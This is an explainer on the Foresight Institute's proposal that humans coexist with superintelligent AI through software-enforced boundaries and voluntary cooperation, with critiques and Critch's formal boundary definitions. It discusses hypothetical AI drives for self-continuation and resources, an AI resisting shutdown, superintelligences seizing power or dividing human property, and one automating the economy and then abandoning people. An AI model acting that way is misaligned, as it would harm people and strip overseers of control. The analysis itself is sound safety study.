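# Capability-secure voluntary cooperation as a strategy for coexisting with superintelligent agents

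## What the proposal is and where it came from

Capability-secure voluntary cooperation is a proposal in AI safety for how people could live alongside AI systems far more intelligent than they are. It is a response to difficulties with the more familiar plan of giving such systems good values. People disagree about what good values are, and philosophers have not settled the question in thousands of years. Even if everyone agreed, engineers might still fail to build those values into a machine. The proposal has a narrower aim, which is that no one, human or AI, should be able to force anyone else. Humans and AIs could still want quite different things. Each would have a boundary around its body, mind, property or software that others may cross only with its consent, and they would cooperate only by agreement.

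The word "capability" comes from computer security, where an object capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource, such as a file, and permits its holder to use it and pass it on. Supporters hope that software built from such references could enforce its boundaries even against a very clever attacker. The main supporters are Mark S. Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann, who write from the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that promotes new technologies. Miller and the engineer Eric Drexler worked out some of the earliest ideas in the 1980s. The plan works only if several premises about security, persuasion, trade and the balance of power are true, and each is open to dispute.

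### The vocabulary

A *superintelligence* is an AI system, or a group of systems, that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program on a phone already beats any grandmaster, and a superintelligence would have a similar advantage in chemistry, contract law and salesmanship. The Foresight paper *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017) uses the word more broadly, applying it to corporations, nation states and civilisation as a whole, and uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a machine that outdoes humans at everything.

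*Value alignment* means giving an AI goals that match human interests. Parents who find a nanny who shares their ideas about what is good for a child don't have to write down every rule, because she will mostly do what they would have done. An AI without that understanding might cause a disaster by following an instruction literally. In a well-known example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine is asked to make paperclips and turns most of the solar system, including its people, into paperclips.

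Economists call a person who acts on someone else's behalf the *agent*, and the person they act for the *principal*. In computing, either may be a program, and the agent needs the principal's permission for what it does. A homeowner who hires a plumber is a principal. She wants a cheap repair, he might prefer a longer job, and she can't tell by looking at the pipe which one it needs. Peterson and her co-authors, drawing on work by Miller and Bill Tulloh, list six things a principal can do about this: select the agent, inspect its internals, limit the actions open to it, explain the request, reward cooperation and monitor the effects. The homeowner reads reviews, hands over the key to the basement but not the one to the safe, describes the leak, pays when the leak stops and tells her neighbours how it went. She can't inspect the plumber's thoughts the way people can read a program's code.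 Any of the six can fail when used alone, so Peterson and her co-authors recommend combining them. They think the list also applies to advanced AI because nothing in it depends on how clever the agent is.

An interaction is *voluntary* when each party can refuse it and chooses to enter it. Buying a loaf of bread is voluntary because the customer can walk out and the baker can decline to serve. Handing a wallet to a mugger is not voluntary, although the victim chooses to do it in a limited sense.

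A change is *Pareto-preferred* (after the economist Vilfredo Pareto) when it makes at least one party better off and none worse off, each by its own standards. For example, two children might swap sandwiches because each prefers the other's. Much of the proposal depends on the link between this idea and consent. People mostly agree to things they expect to benefit from, so a world of voluntary dealings should tend to move in Pareto-preferred directions. Foresight Institute's *Overview*, a chapter of the authors' later book, presents this as a rule of thumb. It has exceptions, because a buyer can be wrong about the benefit and a deal can harm someone outside it. The sale of a drum kit, for instance, may please the shop and the customer but disturb the customer's neighbour.

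A *singleton* is a single agent or organisation that controls the world at the highest level. The proposal needs a *multipolar* world instead, in which power is spread over many agents and none can dominate the rest. *Welcome New Players*, the AI chapter of Foresight Institute's book, accepts that if one entity grows nearly as large as the rest of the world combined, the shared expectation that everyone will deal by consent can collapse.

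### From markets inside computers to a book about civilisation

In 1988 Miller, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Drexler, then at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published three papers about markets inside computers. They were concerned that large networks waste resources, because the programs are written by thousands of people for many different owners and no central scheduler has enough information to decide which program should get processor time next. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) suggested letting the programs buy and sell. Owners of storage and processor time would charge the programs that used them. Each program would pass its costs on to whoever it worked for, perhaps with a royalty added, and the user would pay the final bill. They called this system "agoric", from *agora*, the Greek word for a meeting and market place.

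The idea of boundaries came from the property rights that a market needs. In object-oriented programming, one piece of software (an "object") cannot directly change the contents of another; it can only send messages. Miller and Drexler remarked that computer science had thereby "reinvented the notion of property rights". They wanted to extend the same protection to access rights and computing resources, which objects would hand over only by mutual consent. They also saw an advantage over human law, which can punish a burglar after the burglary. A computer system can prevent the violation altogether, because its rules can limit what a program is able to do. The later proposal for superintelligence makes almost the same point.

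The motive in 1988 was different, though. Miller and Drexler saw "no moral argument" for protecting the freedom of simple programs, and wanted to trust programs with decisions only where prices would lead them to serve the general interest. The idea that an AI might be a party with claims of its own came later.

*Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) compared markets with biological ecosystems and with EURISKO, an early program that could revise its own rules of thumb, as ways to evolve systems more competent than anything people can design directly. It also offered a thought experiment that the group later returned to, which measures the intelligence of whatever is in a box by passing problems and rewards through a window and counting the problems solved. A box of algae and fish will turn light into chemical energy and do little else. A box containing an intelligent person will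 solve many more problems, and one containing an industrial civilisation will solve vastly more. By that measure, a civilisation is more intelligent than any of its members.

Miller spent much of the following decades working on the software side of the idea. His papers on object capabilities, electronic rights and the structure of authority in large programs are on the reading list of Agoric, a company that builds a platform for smart contracts, which are programs that automatically carry out the terms of an agreement.

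The 2017 paper, which he, Peterson and Duettmann wrote for a UCLA colloquium on catastrophic risk, explicitly applies the idea to superintelligence. They used the box to argue that civilisation is already a superintelligence, and that it serves human interests tolerably well because so much of what happens in it is by consent. They argued that civilisation has no overall goal but tends to move towards outcomes that benefit the people involved, much as a plant grows in a certain direction. They would rather fit new machine intelligences into this arrangement than replace it with a single machine with a well-chosen goal.

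The paper also covers biological and nanotechnological weapons, and Peterson and her co-authors treat computer security as a precondition for reducing all of these risks. An automated system that watches for illicit weapons, for instance, is only as trustworthy as its software. They argue that even if the first AGI is perfectly contained, knowledge of how to build AGIs will spread, and someone will eventually release one. After that, only the mechanisms that other systems use to enforce agreed rules will constrain it, and an attacker who controls the underlying computers can switch those mechanisms off. A world that is safe against AGI must therefore already be safe against hackers. This inference seems sound, but it shows only that security is necessary, not that it is sufficient. Peterson and her co-authors offered their proposals as a set of options for discussion and said that these did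 not form a single coherent strategy.

Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, a 182-page book by the same three people, followed in 2022 and came closer to being one. It describes civilisation as a game that each generation inherits, played by humans, institutions and eventually AIs, and examines how the players can cooperate and defend themselves better, both now and once AI arrives. An early response, Bayesian Investor's blog post *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (July 2022), expressed some doubt, calling the book "very optimistic" about AIs being cooperative.

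In October 2024 a revised and much simplified version appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Duettmann (2024) explained in *Gaming the Future* that the revision gives background to Foresight's AI grants and to "d/acc", a school of thought associated with Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, that favours speeding up defensive technologies in particular. Some claims are weaker than in the original overview, which has blockchain making institutions "incorruptible" and smart contracts democratising the right of contract. The new summary omits the first claim and says only that smart contracts "might" do the second. Both versions centrally recommend voluntary cooperation backed by computer security.

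### Who holds the view, and what Foresight does now

Duettmann is Foresight's chief executive. Peterson co-founded the organisation, in 1987 by its own account, and is a past president. Miller is the computer scientist among the three and, according to Agoric, its chief scientist. The 2017 paper and *Gaming the Future* both quote Drexler often, but he did not co-write either. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made nanotechnology famous. Duettmann credits Miller, working with Drexler, with the key ideas behind Paretotopia, Drexler's word for a range of futures in which nearly everyone is far better off than today.

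It is harder to say who else supports the proposal. In the acknowledgements, Duettmann thanks many seminar speakers, including the economists Robin Hanson and Tyler Cowen and the computer scientist Gernot Heiser. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote a friendly blurb. But giving a talk or writing a blurb does not mean that someone agrees humans can coexist with superintelligence in this way.

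Foresight Institute now calls its work in this area secure AI. Its *Secure AI* page, as of August 2026, gives its aim as helping researchers and entrepreneurs use computer science, cryptography and security to improve cooperation "across humans and ultimately AIs". The institute runs seminars and workshops, supports seven fellows a year in the area, awards a $10,000 prize for security that ordinary people can use, and maintains a "tech tree", a map of possible technical routes to secure and beneficial AI. It also offers researchers funding, office space and local computing power through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, hubs in San Francisco and Berlin whose stated purpose is to counter the concentration of computing power, talent and decisions in AI. A typical grant is $10,000 to $100,000, according to a May 2026 listing on Effective Altruism's website. In an earlier call for AI safety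 projects, the institute planned to give out about $5 million a year.

These sums are small compared with what AI companies spend, and only part of the money funds work relevant to the proposal. Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) contrast the programme with the many funders who focus on aligning AI systems, and list computer security and the study of scenarios with many AI agents among its priorities. But the programme also covers neurotechnology and automated research, which someone could support without agreeing with *Gaming the Future*.

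### How it differs from alignment and from control

Peterson and her co-authors contrast their approach with that of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk. In their account, Bostrom mainly worries about a sudden takeover by the first AGI, and his main remedy is to give that AGI the right top-level goal beforehand. They object that this makes safety depend on answering some of the hardest questions in moral philosophy, with no assurance that anyone will do so before the technology arrives. They also doubt that the remedy is the best use of whatever influence people have. They argue that if humans can choose the first AGI's goal, humans can also stop it from taking over and ensure that many parties deploy such systems at once for many different ends.

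That last step looks too quick. One laboratory can in principle shape the goals of a system it is building, but it might well be unable to spread comparable systems across many owners, on computers that none of them can break into. That would require getting rivals to cooperate and replacing a great deal of software.

Another approach is to keep an AI under its developer's command. The AI need not have good values of its own, so long as it does what it is told, accepts correction and shuts down on request. In the language of principals and agents, the developer remains the principal of every copy. The Foresight proposal accepts that a principal may limit and monitor an agent, and its six techniques are largely ways to do so. Its concern is power that nothing else checks. It draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's point that political thought advanced when people stopped asking who should rule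 and began to ask whether there had to be a single ruler. A perfectly obedient superintelligence controlled by one company would raise the question of who should rule again, since the company would be close to being a singleton. Under the proposal, AIs would answer to many different principals, some might answer to none, and the boundaries would have to hold in either case.

The book's AI chapter says that in a voluntary, multipolar world "we need not worry about their goal structure", meaning the goals of future intelligences. But it also says that human cooperation relies heavily on shame and on most people being poor at hiding their motives, and it expects that it will be difficult to build artificial agents that feel the cost of doing wrong in a comparable way. It describes an agent with an unlimited ability to fake its intentions as frightening. The proposal is therefore still concerned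 to some extent with what goes on inside an AI, even though the plan is for safety not to depend on it.

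## The argument, premise by premise

The list below reconstructs the argument from the 2017 paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann and the AI chapter of *Gaming the Future*. Neither work lays out its case in numbered steps, and the list is tidier than either.

1. Agreement on values is out of reach, but humans and AIs can respect each other's boundaries without it.
2. Engineers can build software boundaries whose strength does not depend on the attacker's intelligence. Such boundaries can hold on real machines, and people can deploy them in time.
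3. Behind such boundaries interaction is voluntary, so it benefits each party by its own standards.
4. AIs gain more from dealing with humans than from attacking or displacing them.
5. No agent or coalition becomes strong enough to break the framework.

If all five premises are true, humans and superintelligent AIs can coexist without a shared goal. Coexistence here means people keep their lives, their property and a real ability to refuse.

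### Where the premises come from

Premise 1 rests partly on human disagreement, but Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* also gives a reason to expect AIs to develop values that nobody chose for them. Evolution favoured parents who kept their children alive, and parents came to love their children for their own sake. AIs that specialise in many different trades could likewise start to care about things that began as means to an end. Nobody could list such values in advance, so the chapter recommends a system in which the parties never have to agree on any one thing.

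Premise 2 combines three claims, and someone could accept the mathematics and still expect the premise as a whole to fail. The claim about intelligence rests on mathematical proofs about software. Peterson and colleagues argue that if a program is proven to have no way in, even a genius can't find one, and that engineers could finish such a program well before anyone builds an AGI. But the proof describes an idealised machine, and the real chip might contain a hidden trap door. Whether people will deploy such software in time depends mostly on cost and habit. Most of the techniques date from the 1960s and 1970s, and industry has not widely adopted them.

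Premise 3 relies on the rule of thumb that voluntary deals benefit both sides, so it has the same exceptions. To tell the good deals from the bad ones, an outsider would need a theory of what is good for people, and the proposal was supposed to make such a theory unnecessary.

For premise 4, Peterson and her co-authors expect that AIs, like people, will achieve most of their goals best by cooperating with others. The book also appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade. Premise 5 is about size. An agent that is small compared with everyone else combined needs their help, so it has an interest in keeping the rules. An agent that expects to outgrow the rest has much less interest in keeping them, and the book warns that fear of such an agent could start a war before the agent exists.

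### Drives for resources

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, has suggested that any advanced intelligence will have a few basic drives, whatever its final goals. Foresight Institute mentions two of them, the drives to continue existing and to acquire resources. A machine that proves theorems and a machine that grows tomatoes can both do more with extra electricity, and neither can do anything once switched off. Writers on AI risk usually treat these drives as a main source of danger.

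The book's AI chapter claims that they "are not problematic when they can only be achieved via voluntary cooperation". Suppose the tomato machine can get land only by buying or renting it. It then has a reason to offer landowners something they want, and the more land it seeks, the more it has to offer. Human ambition already works a bit like this in a well-run market.

*Institutional AI* (2026) makes a related argument, apparently without requiring the AIs to have better goals. Agents may keep any goals, including a preference for deception, as long as an institution outside their code makes misconduct unprofitable in expectation. The same research group tested this in simulated markets where competing AI sellers choose how much to produce and can collude by producing less. They measured how much the sellers colluded, and how much consumers were harmed, under monitoring and sanctions. This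 approach differs from the Foresight proposal, which favors making violations impossible, and it requires someone strong enough to impose the sanctions.

The claim about drives is close to true by definition, since an agent that can satisfy a drive only by consent can't satisfy it by force. But the claim depends on the word "only", and an agent that badly wants more computers has a standing reason to look for ways to get them that nobody thought to block. Some resources, such as minerals on an asteroid, have no owner whose consent it would need. AIs could also do people a lot of harm without breaking any rule. If they outbid everyone for farmland and electricity, every sale could be voluntary and people with nothing to sell could still go hungry.

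The drive to continue existing raises a different difficulty, because an AI that rents its computers has to accept being switched off if the owner ends the lease. An AI that respects the boundary then loses everything it has, and an offer of future trade is worth nothing to it. So the drives are harmless if premises 2 and 5 are true, but they make those premises harder to satisfy.

### Civilisation as an existing superintelligence

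As their main evidence that such a framework can work, supporters say that people already live in one. The civilisation that Peterson and her co-authors call a superintelligence has no *utility function*, a rule that scores every possible outcome so that an agent can aim for the best. They think its safety depends on this lack. Many parties pursue different ends, and none can impose a single score on the rest.

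In *2. Skim the Manual*, Duettmann (2025) explains how this can work using a trip to the post office. The customer doesn't need to know about lorries and flight schedules, and the clerk doesn't need to know that the parcel is a birthday present. They make requests of each other through a simple routine and keep their own knowledge to themselves. Long chains of such requests produce things that no single person knows how to make. Duettmann borrows Leonard Read's example of a pencil, which takes thousands of people, most of them strangers to one another.

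She also gives evidence that civilisation serves its members. Around 1820, nine in ten people lived on less than $1.90 a day, and by 2015 only about one in ten did. Rates of violent death have fallen far since prehistory, although she acknowledges that the decline has been imperfect, especially recently.

The idea also appears outside Foresight. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that more powerful AI will come from societies of humans and AI agents, perhaps eight billion people dealing with hundreds of billions of agents, rather than from a single colossal machine. It compares the usual method of training AIs on human feedback to a parent correcting a child, which won't scale to billions of agents. It calls for as much work on institutions for agents as on the agents themselves.

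Peterson and her co-authors go further, arguing that civilisation has already been tested against superintelligences and survived. Their definition of superintelligence includes corporations and nation states, which deal with one another mostly by consent. They concede that such institutions still work at human speed on tasks that cannot be split up.

A more important difference is that corporations and states are made of people. A company trying to poison a town would need the cooperation of chemists, drivers and accountants, any of whom could refuse or ring a journalist. It would also need customers. An AI enterprise with AI staff and AI customers would have none of these constraints. We have historical evidence only of how people fare alongside powerful organisations that can't function without them.

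Peterson and her co-authors partly concede this in their 2017 paper. They argue that civilisation serves human interests only while humans have skills or capital to offer in exchange, and they expect AGI to leave human skills with little or no economic value. Their remedy is "Inheritance Day", an idea from Drexler's 1986 book. Everyone alive on a chosen day would receive an equal, tradeable share of the unclaimed resources of space. Most of each share would be held in trust at first, so that people with no experience of owning such resources don't sell them for far too little. The proposal implies that civilisation as it stands would not be enough to serve human interests.

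*Interactive Alignment* (2026) starts from a similar worry. It considers a future in which AI agents replace humans in all productive work and make most decisions about who gets what. In its simulation, the agents choose which seeds to plant, whether to trade with one another, and how much of the output to share with humans rather than invest. The paper examines which constitutional principles would keep the agents sharing. Because the humans have no labour to bargain with, their portion depends on the agents continuing to choose to follow a rule.

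Peterson and her co-authors themselves limit the analogy further, to a *slow takeoff*, in which AI passes human ability gradually and in many places at once. They agree with Bostrom that a sudden rise is more likely.

### The Constitution and Madison's angels

Supporters cite the US Constitution as their example of a deliberately designed framework. In their view, its founders had to create a very powerful institution out of people who could not be trusted with power, so they focused on preventing tyranny. The 2017 paper calls this "depessimizing", which means trying to avoid the worst outcomes rather than reach the best one. The founders gave each official limited powers, set the branches of government against one another and left much to the states. This makes government slow, which the book considers a drawback worth accepting.

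Both works quote James Madison's remark that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. It comes from *The Federalist No. 51*, a February 1788 essay defending the proposed Constitution. The book suggests, half seriously, that Madison saw large institutions as superintelligences and was terrified of the value alignment problem. That's a stretch, but his lesson carries over. Designers who can't rely on people to be good should arrange matters so that ambitious people check one another.

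The arrangement depends on the parties being roughly equal in strength, and Madison tried to make them so. He thought the legislature was the strongest branch and should be divided. He thought the executive was weak and might need strengthening, so he discussed giving it a veto. He could adjust their strength this way because a constitution sets the powers of offices. Amending a document would not divide a superintelligence unless people already had power over it.

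Madison made a similar assumption about people. Teaching American History's commentary *Federalist 51* describes the condition he imagined before government, in which stronger people oppress weaker ones but are still affected by the efforts of the weak to protect themselves. Even the strong therefore have something to gain from a government that protects everybody. A superintelligence might be too strong for human efforts at self-protection to affect it. Carlsmith (2024), in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, gives the shortest version of this concern, which is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He calls the argument "very far from airtight", which is fair, because although being stronger removes one of Madison's reasons for restraint, it doesn't by itself give anyone a motive to do harm.

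Duettmann's own explanation of why the Constitution lasts has the same weakness. She says each political faction would like to rewrite it, but none dares to call a convention because the others might win. A faction that was certain of winning would call one.

The founders also knew a great deal about how people behave. Peterson and her co-authors accept that less is known about how AI behaves. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) offers seven principles for such institutions but says that knowledge of how autonomous agents respond to institutional rules is still limited. It proposes experiments to compare arrangements, which seems a sensible place to start.

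### What happened to the weaker parties

Duettmann's chapter discusses territorial wars but not slavery or colonial conquest, which are hard cases for both analogies because civilisation and constitutions failed to protect people who could not defend themselves.

The 2017 paper says the US Constitution kept most of its integrity for its first 150 years. For about half of that time, it protected slavery. It counted an enslaved person as three-fifths of a person when allotting seats in Congress, which gave slaveholding states extra votes, and it required the return of people who escaped across state lines. The checks and balances worked in the sense that no faction became a tyrant over the others, but enslaved people were not one of the factions. Slavery ended across the country in 1865, after a civil war.

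Relations between states followed a similar pattern. Duettmann praises the Peace of Westphalia, which in 1648 ended thirty years of religious war in Europe by letting each state settle religion within its own borders. It is a good example of coexistence without shared values, but between parties who had failed to defeat one another. European powers were meanwhile seizing land in the Americas and shipping Africans across the Atlantic. When their successors met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 to agree on rules for claiming African territory, no African state was represented, and having a way to respect each other's claims made it easier for the powers to ignore everyone else's.

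A balance of power among AIs could work the same way. Several superintelligences might keep one another in check and still agree to divide up what humans own. Humans would be safe only if some of the powerful parties treated human boundaries as part of the arrangement.

The same history counts against the idea that people are safe while they have something to offer. Enslaved people had valuable skills and conquered peoples had valuable land, and this value attracted their attackers. The victims had no way to make others ask before taking. Inheritance Day has the same problem, since a title deed to an asteroid is worth very little if no one will enforce it.

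Supporters can reasonably reply that these cases show why boundaries matter. The book's AI chapter makes a similar point about cruelty to animals, which it attributes to the lack of any voluntary framework between species. It adds that humans, unlike animals, have a chance to set up boundaries in advance with the intelligences they create. Software boundaries might also be better than any that conquered peoples had, such as forts that a bigger army could overwhelm, because even a superintelligence can't find a flaw in a program that has none. If premise 2 is true, the weak could have a defence that does not get worse as the strong get stronger. But it would protect only their computers, and their bodies and land would still need some other protection.

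Supporters can also point out that slavery was abolished and that violence has declined. This is evidence that civilisation can improve, though it may not be evidence for boundaries alone. Duettmann thinks that cooperation made people more empathetic, and abolitionists did appeal to sympathy for fellow human beings. She suggests in a footnote that future entities might cooperate without empathy, and perhaps they could. But if empathy caused much of this progress among humans, the record partly supports the importance of shared values, which people can do without according to premise 1.

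### Which premises carry the conclusion

The argument needs both premises 2 and 4 because neither, as supporters state it, is strong enough alone. Premise 2 covers software, and an intruder can still smash the machine that the software runs on. If unbreakable boundaries surrounded every body, home and computer, it would not matter what AIs wanted or how large one of them grew. Boundaries would be unnecessary if every AI always did better by dealing with humans, but the 2017 paper says only that *most* AI goals favour cooperation, and a single powerful exception could be fatal.

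In the version supporters defend, the conclusion depends on both premises 2 and 5. Without a balance of power, a dominant agent could ignore the secure software and seize the power stations. The balance also needs secure software, because a clever intruder could otherwise take over the computers that everyone else relies on for defence, and the balance would not last long. Even together, the two premises do not solve the problem of Berlin, in which the strong respect only one another. Premise 4 can help by giving AIs a reason to include humans, but sympathy or a fear of setting a bad precedent might serve instead. Premise 4 therefore strengthens the argument but is not the only way to complete it.

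The argument does not need the pessimistic half of premise 1. If everybody agreed on values, coexistence would be easier, though there would be less reason to prefer this plan to value alignment. The other half is essential because the parties must at least recognise the same boundaries, which is itself a kind of agreement.

Premise 3 is that deals benefit both sides, which makes coexistence pleasant as well as peaceful. People could survive a fair number of bad deals, but they need to be able to say no. An AI that could persuade anyone to do anything would have no reason to attack secure software, because it could get the password by asking the owner.

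## Respecting boundaries instead of sharing values

According to premise 1, humans and AIs can respect each other's boundaries without agreeing about what is good. Engineers could try to build a boundary that an AI is unable to cross (an *enforced* boundary), just as a locked door stops a burglar whatever he thinks about property. Or they could try to build an AI that is unwilling to cross the boundary (an *internalised* boundary), like an honest neighbour who stays out even when the door is unlocked.

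Foresight's plan relies on enforcement. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), a guide to the early literature, reports Miller's view that the danger comes from a gross imbalance of power and has little to do with AI as such, and that good security is the solution. Other researchers have asked what an AI would need to know to respect a boundary voluntarily. In 2022, Andrew Critch began his *«Boundaries» Sequence*, a series of LessWrong posts. David Dalrymple ("davidad") then made boundaries part of a larger plan for safe AI.

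In a later essay in the series that began with *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Carlsmith says that in Yudkowsky's view, only hard power and ethics can make an agent respect a boundary. Yudkowsky expects AIs to have all of the power and none of the ethics, so no boundary would hold them back. Foresight hopes to change the balance of power, and the internalised approach tries to give AIs a small part of the ethics.

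An enforced boundary needs no goodwill from the AI, but it protects only things that someone can lock, which excludes a river, for example. An internalised boundary could protect anything that engineers can describe, but they have to describe it exactly and get the AI to care about it, which is part of the alignment problem. It might be a much easier part, since nobody has to decide what makes a good life.

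### Why bargaining needs a boundary

Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) starts its case for giving boundaries a special role from a gap in utility theory. The standard axioms don't fix the zero point of a person's utility function, so they don't mark any outcome as "no gain, no loss". If u describes someone's preferences, then 3u + 10 describes them equally well, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

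Theories of bargaining need such a mark. The best known, by the mathematician John Nash, picks the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the *disagreement point*, which is what each party would have without a deal.

Suppose Ana has a van and Ben has a market stall. Each can make £20 a day alone, and together they can make £100. If they care only about money, and value each pound equally, Nash's solution gives each of them their £20 plus half of the extra £60, so both take home £50.

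Now suppose Ana can wreck the stall if Ben refuses, and the damage would cost him £60. His fallback drops from £20 to minus £40, and the same calculation gives Ana £80 and Ben £20. Ben now works with Ana all day for what he could have earned alone. If she could do more damage, she could leave him with even less. He still signs, because he prefers the deal to a wrecked stall, and Ana never carries out the threat.

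This deal benefits both sides when measured from the disagreement point, so premise 3 means very little until something fixes that point. Critch answers that each party needs a place to walk away to that is protected from whatever happens in the negotiation. For many people this is their home. Nash wrote in 1953, three years after publishing his solution, that what people do in a negotiation can affect what they get outside it.

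Critch suggests looking first for a physical barrier around each party, then for a protective social convention. If neither exists, he asks whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which party they would be. That test may be a good guide to fairness, but a hypothetical agreement doesn't stop anyone from using force.

A protected fallback can also be a poor one. If Ben could earn nothing alone, he would get £40 and Ana £60, even if neither threatened the other. Boundaries protect what people already have, so a person who starts with little will still bargain from a weak position.

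### The formal definition

The boundaries in Foresight's proposal are rules about what others may do. Critch wants boundaries that an observer could find by measurement, without first knowing anyone's rights. His examples include a cell membrane, skin, a garden fence, a firewall and a national border, and he says he doesn't mean just any constraint or social norm.

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) defines a living system as a part of the world with an interior, which Critch calls the *viscera*, and a boundary that approximately separates the interior from everything else. Some features of the boundary carry influence outwards and others carry it inwards. Together, the boundary and interior make decisions that keep this arrangement going.

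To make this precise, Critch describes the entire world at time t by a state Wₜ, with no details left out. He assumes that the future depends on the past only through the present. He then splits each state into four parts that cover everything and don't overlap:

- Vₜ is the interior. For a woman sitting at home, this includes her organs and thoughts.
- Aₜ is the active boundary, the features that the interior mainly controls, such as her hands and voice.
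- Pₜ is the passive boundary, the features that the environment mainly controls, such as what reaches her eyes and ears.
- Eₜ is the environment, meaning everything else.

Influence should flow from the environment through P to the interior, and from the interior through A to the environment. Critch measures how much takes another route:

Infil(φ) = Agg over t ≥ 0 of Mut( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ) )

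Exfil(φ) = Agg over t ≥ 0 of Mut( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | (Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ) )

Here φ is a probability distribution over complete histories of the world. Mut(X ; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning Y would help someone who already knows Z to predict X. Agg combines the results for all the time steps into one number, such as their average or maximum. The subscript t+1 refers to the next time step.

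*Infiltration* measures how much knowing about the outside world helps to predict the woman's next interior state and actions, once an observer already knows her present interior, actions and perceptions. Suppose each step lasts a second. If the doorbell rings and she gets up, the observer already knows what she heard, so knowing about the bell doesn't improve the prediction. If odourless gas is drifting towards her, knowing about the gas does help to predict the state of her lungs, so infiltration is above zero.

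*Exfiltration* is the same idea in the other direction. A secret she tells a friend leaves through her voice, but if a scanner next door reads her brain, her thoughts affect the outside world without her doing anything. The boundary is perfect if both quantities are zero. Real boundaries leak, so Critch requires only that the separation hold approximately.

The decision-making part of the definition uses a *decision rule*, a function that takes (V, A, P) and gives probabilities for the next V and A. E is not an input, so the rule can describe the woman perfectly only when infiltration is zero. Critch counts her as surviving over a period if some decision rule keeps describing her well. The rule need not be wise, because the test is how well it predicts her behaviour, so a person who makes terrible decisions has as much of a boundary as anyone else.

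This part of the definition matters because the formula for infiltration, read literally, can miss a shooting. If the time steps are very short, a bullet spends at least one of them in the skin, where it belongs to the passive boundary. An observer who knows everything about the skin at that moment can predict the wound without knowing about the gun, so infiltration is close to zero. Critch doesn't think the length of the steps is crucial, but in this case the definition covers the shooting only because the victim's decision rule stops working.

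Crossing a boundary does not always violate it. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Bailey's own decision rule leads Bailey to open its membrane, which is the closest equivalent to consent in the mathematics, Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it.

Critch hopes that agents with nothing else in common could naturally agree on boundaries. His measures of boundaries use only information and causation, so two very different minds could check them and get the same answer, whereas preferences vary from one mind to the next. If this were right, Premise 1 would be much more secure. Critch calls the idea speculation, though he thinks there is a theorem to be found. Even with a theorem, an agent could recognise a boundary and still violate it.

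Researchers still refer to the definition. Later posts that link to *Part 3a* include *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (December 2025) and *An Informal Definition of Goals for Embedded Agents* (March 2026). But the work remains largely theoretical. The formulas take complete states of the world as inputs, so calculating them for a real person would require first replacing those states with a much simpler model.

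### Dalrymple's minimal specification

Dalrymple wants to use boundaries as a short list of things an AI must not do. In his proposal, the Open Agency Architecture, people would use AI assistance to build a detailed mathematical model of the world. They would write down, in the language of the model, conditions that any acceptable plan must satisfy. They would keep a superintelligence in a box and take out only plans that provably meet these conditions and cover limited tasks over limited periods.

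Dalrymple conjectures that a fairly small set of conditions, all understandable to people, would make an existential catastrophe very unlikely. Much of the set would forbid violating humans' boundaries. *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) borrows the software term "minimum viable product", which means the simplest version worth releasing. Dalrymple commented that the post described his current best hope well.

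This plan combines the two approaches. The box and the proof enforce a description of human boundaries rather than a wall around each human. The AI doesn't have to care about people, which Dalrymple counts as an advantage. But the box has to hold, and the model has to be accurate about anything that could kill people.

The specification is deliberately limited. The compilation quotes an explanation that the plan could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer. A tumour grows inside the person's boundary, so an AI that removed it would be crossing the boundary it was supposed to protect.

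In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a written dialogue from February 2024, Dalrymple agrees that boundaries would not be sufficient for safety. People would probably have to specify clean air and clean water separately, along with a manageable number of other things. He says his ultimate goal is to formalise rules against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation. The dialogue puts his funding at about £50 million from the British government over three years.

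### Hard cases

Clean air belongs on the separate list because the formula alone can't protect it. Soot from a factory enters people's lungs without their deciding anything, which looks like infiltration, but so does the carbon dioxide in a neighbour's breath. A reader of the dialogue asks how much of which toxins would count as a violation. The formula measures information, not harm, and has no threshold. It can also miss pollution entirely. If the air is equally filthy in every history that φ allows, knowing about the filth doesn't help to predict anything, so the measured infiltration from it is zero. Someone has to choose clean air as the comparison and decide how much soot is too much.

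A neighbour who builds a high wall may leave a vegetable garden in the shade. Nothing has entered the garden, and the gardener can see the wall, so infiltration doesn't describe her complaint. Critch's second rule describes the environment, and it works well only while the environment stays hospitable to the living system. That condition might count against the wall if she depends on the vegetables. But almost everything people build changes someone's surroundings, and the mathematics doesn't establish a right to sunlight. English law can grant a window a right to light after twenty years, while American courts have mostly refused to grant one.

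This case could be fatal on a larger scale. A commenter on the compilation imagines an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until humans have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies, even though the AI has crossed no boundary. The compilation's author replies that breaking an agreement to support people would be a kind of theft. That is reasonable, but it applies only to an AI that made such an agreement.

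Whether the formula counts a stolen password as exfiltration depends on how the thief got it. It does if he picked up faint signals leaking from the owner's computer, provided the computer counts as part of her. If she typed the password into a fake website, or an AI persuaded her to hand it over, the formula doesn't count it, because the password left through her own action. When the thief then logs in, the bank's computer receives a correct password through the proper channel. People can call this a break-in only if they have already agreed that the account is hers.

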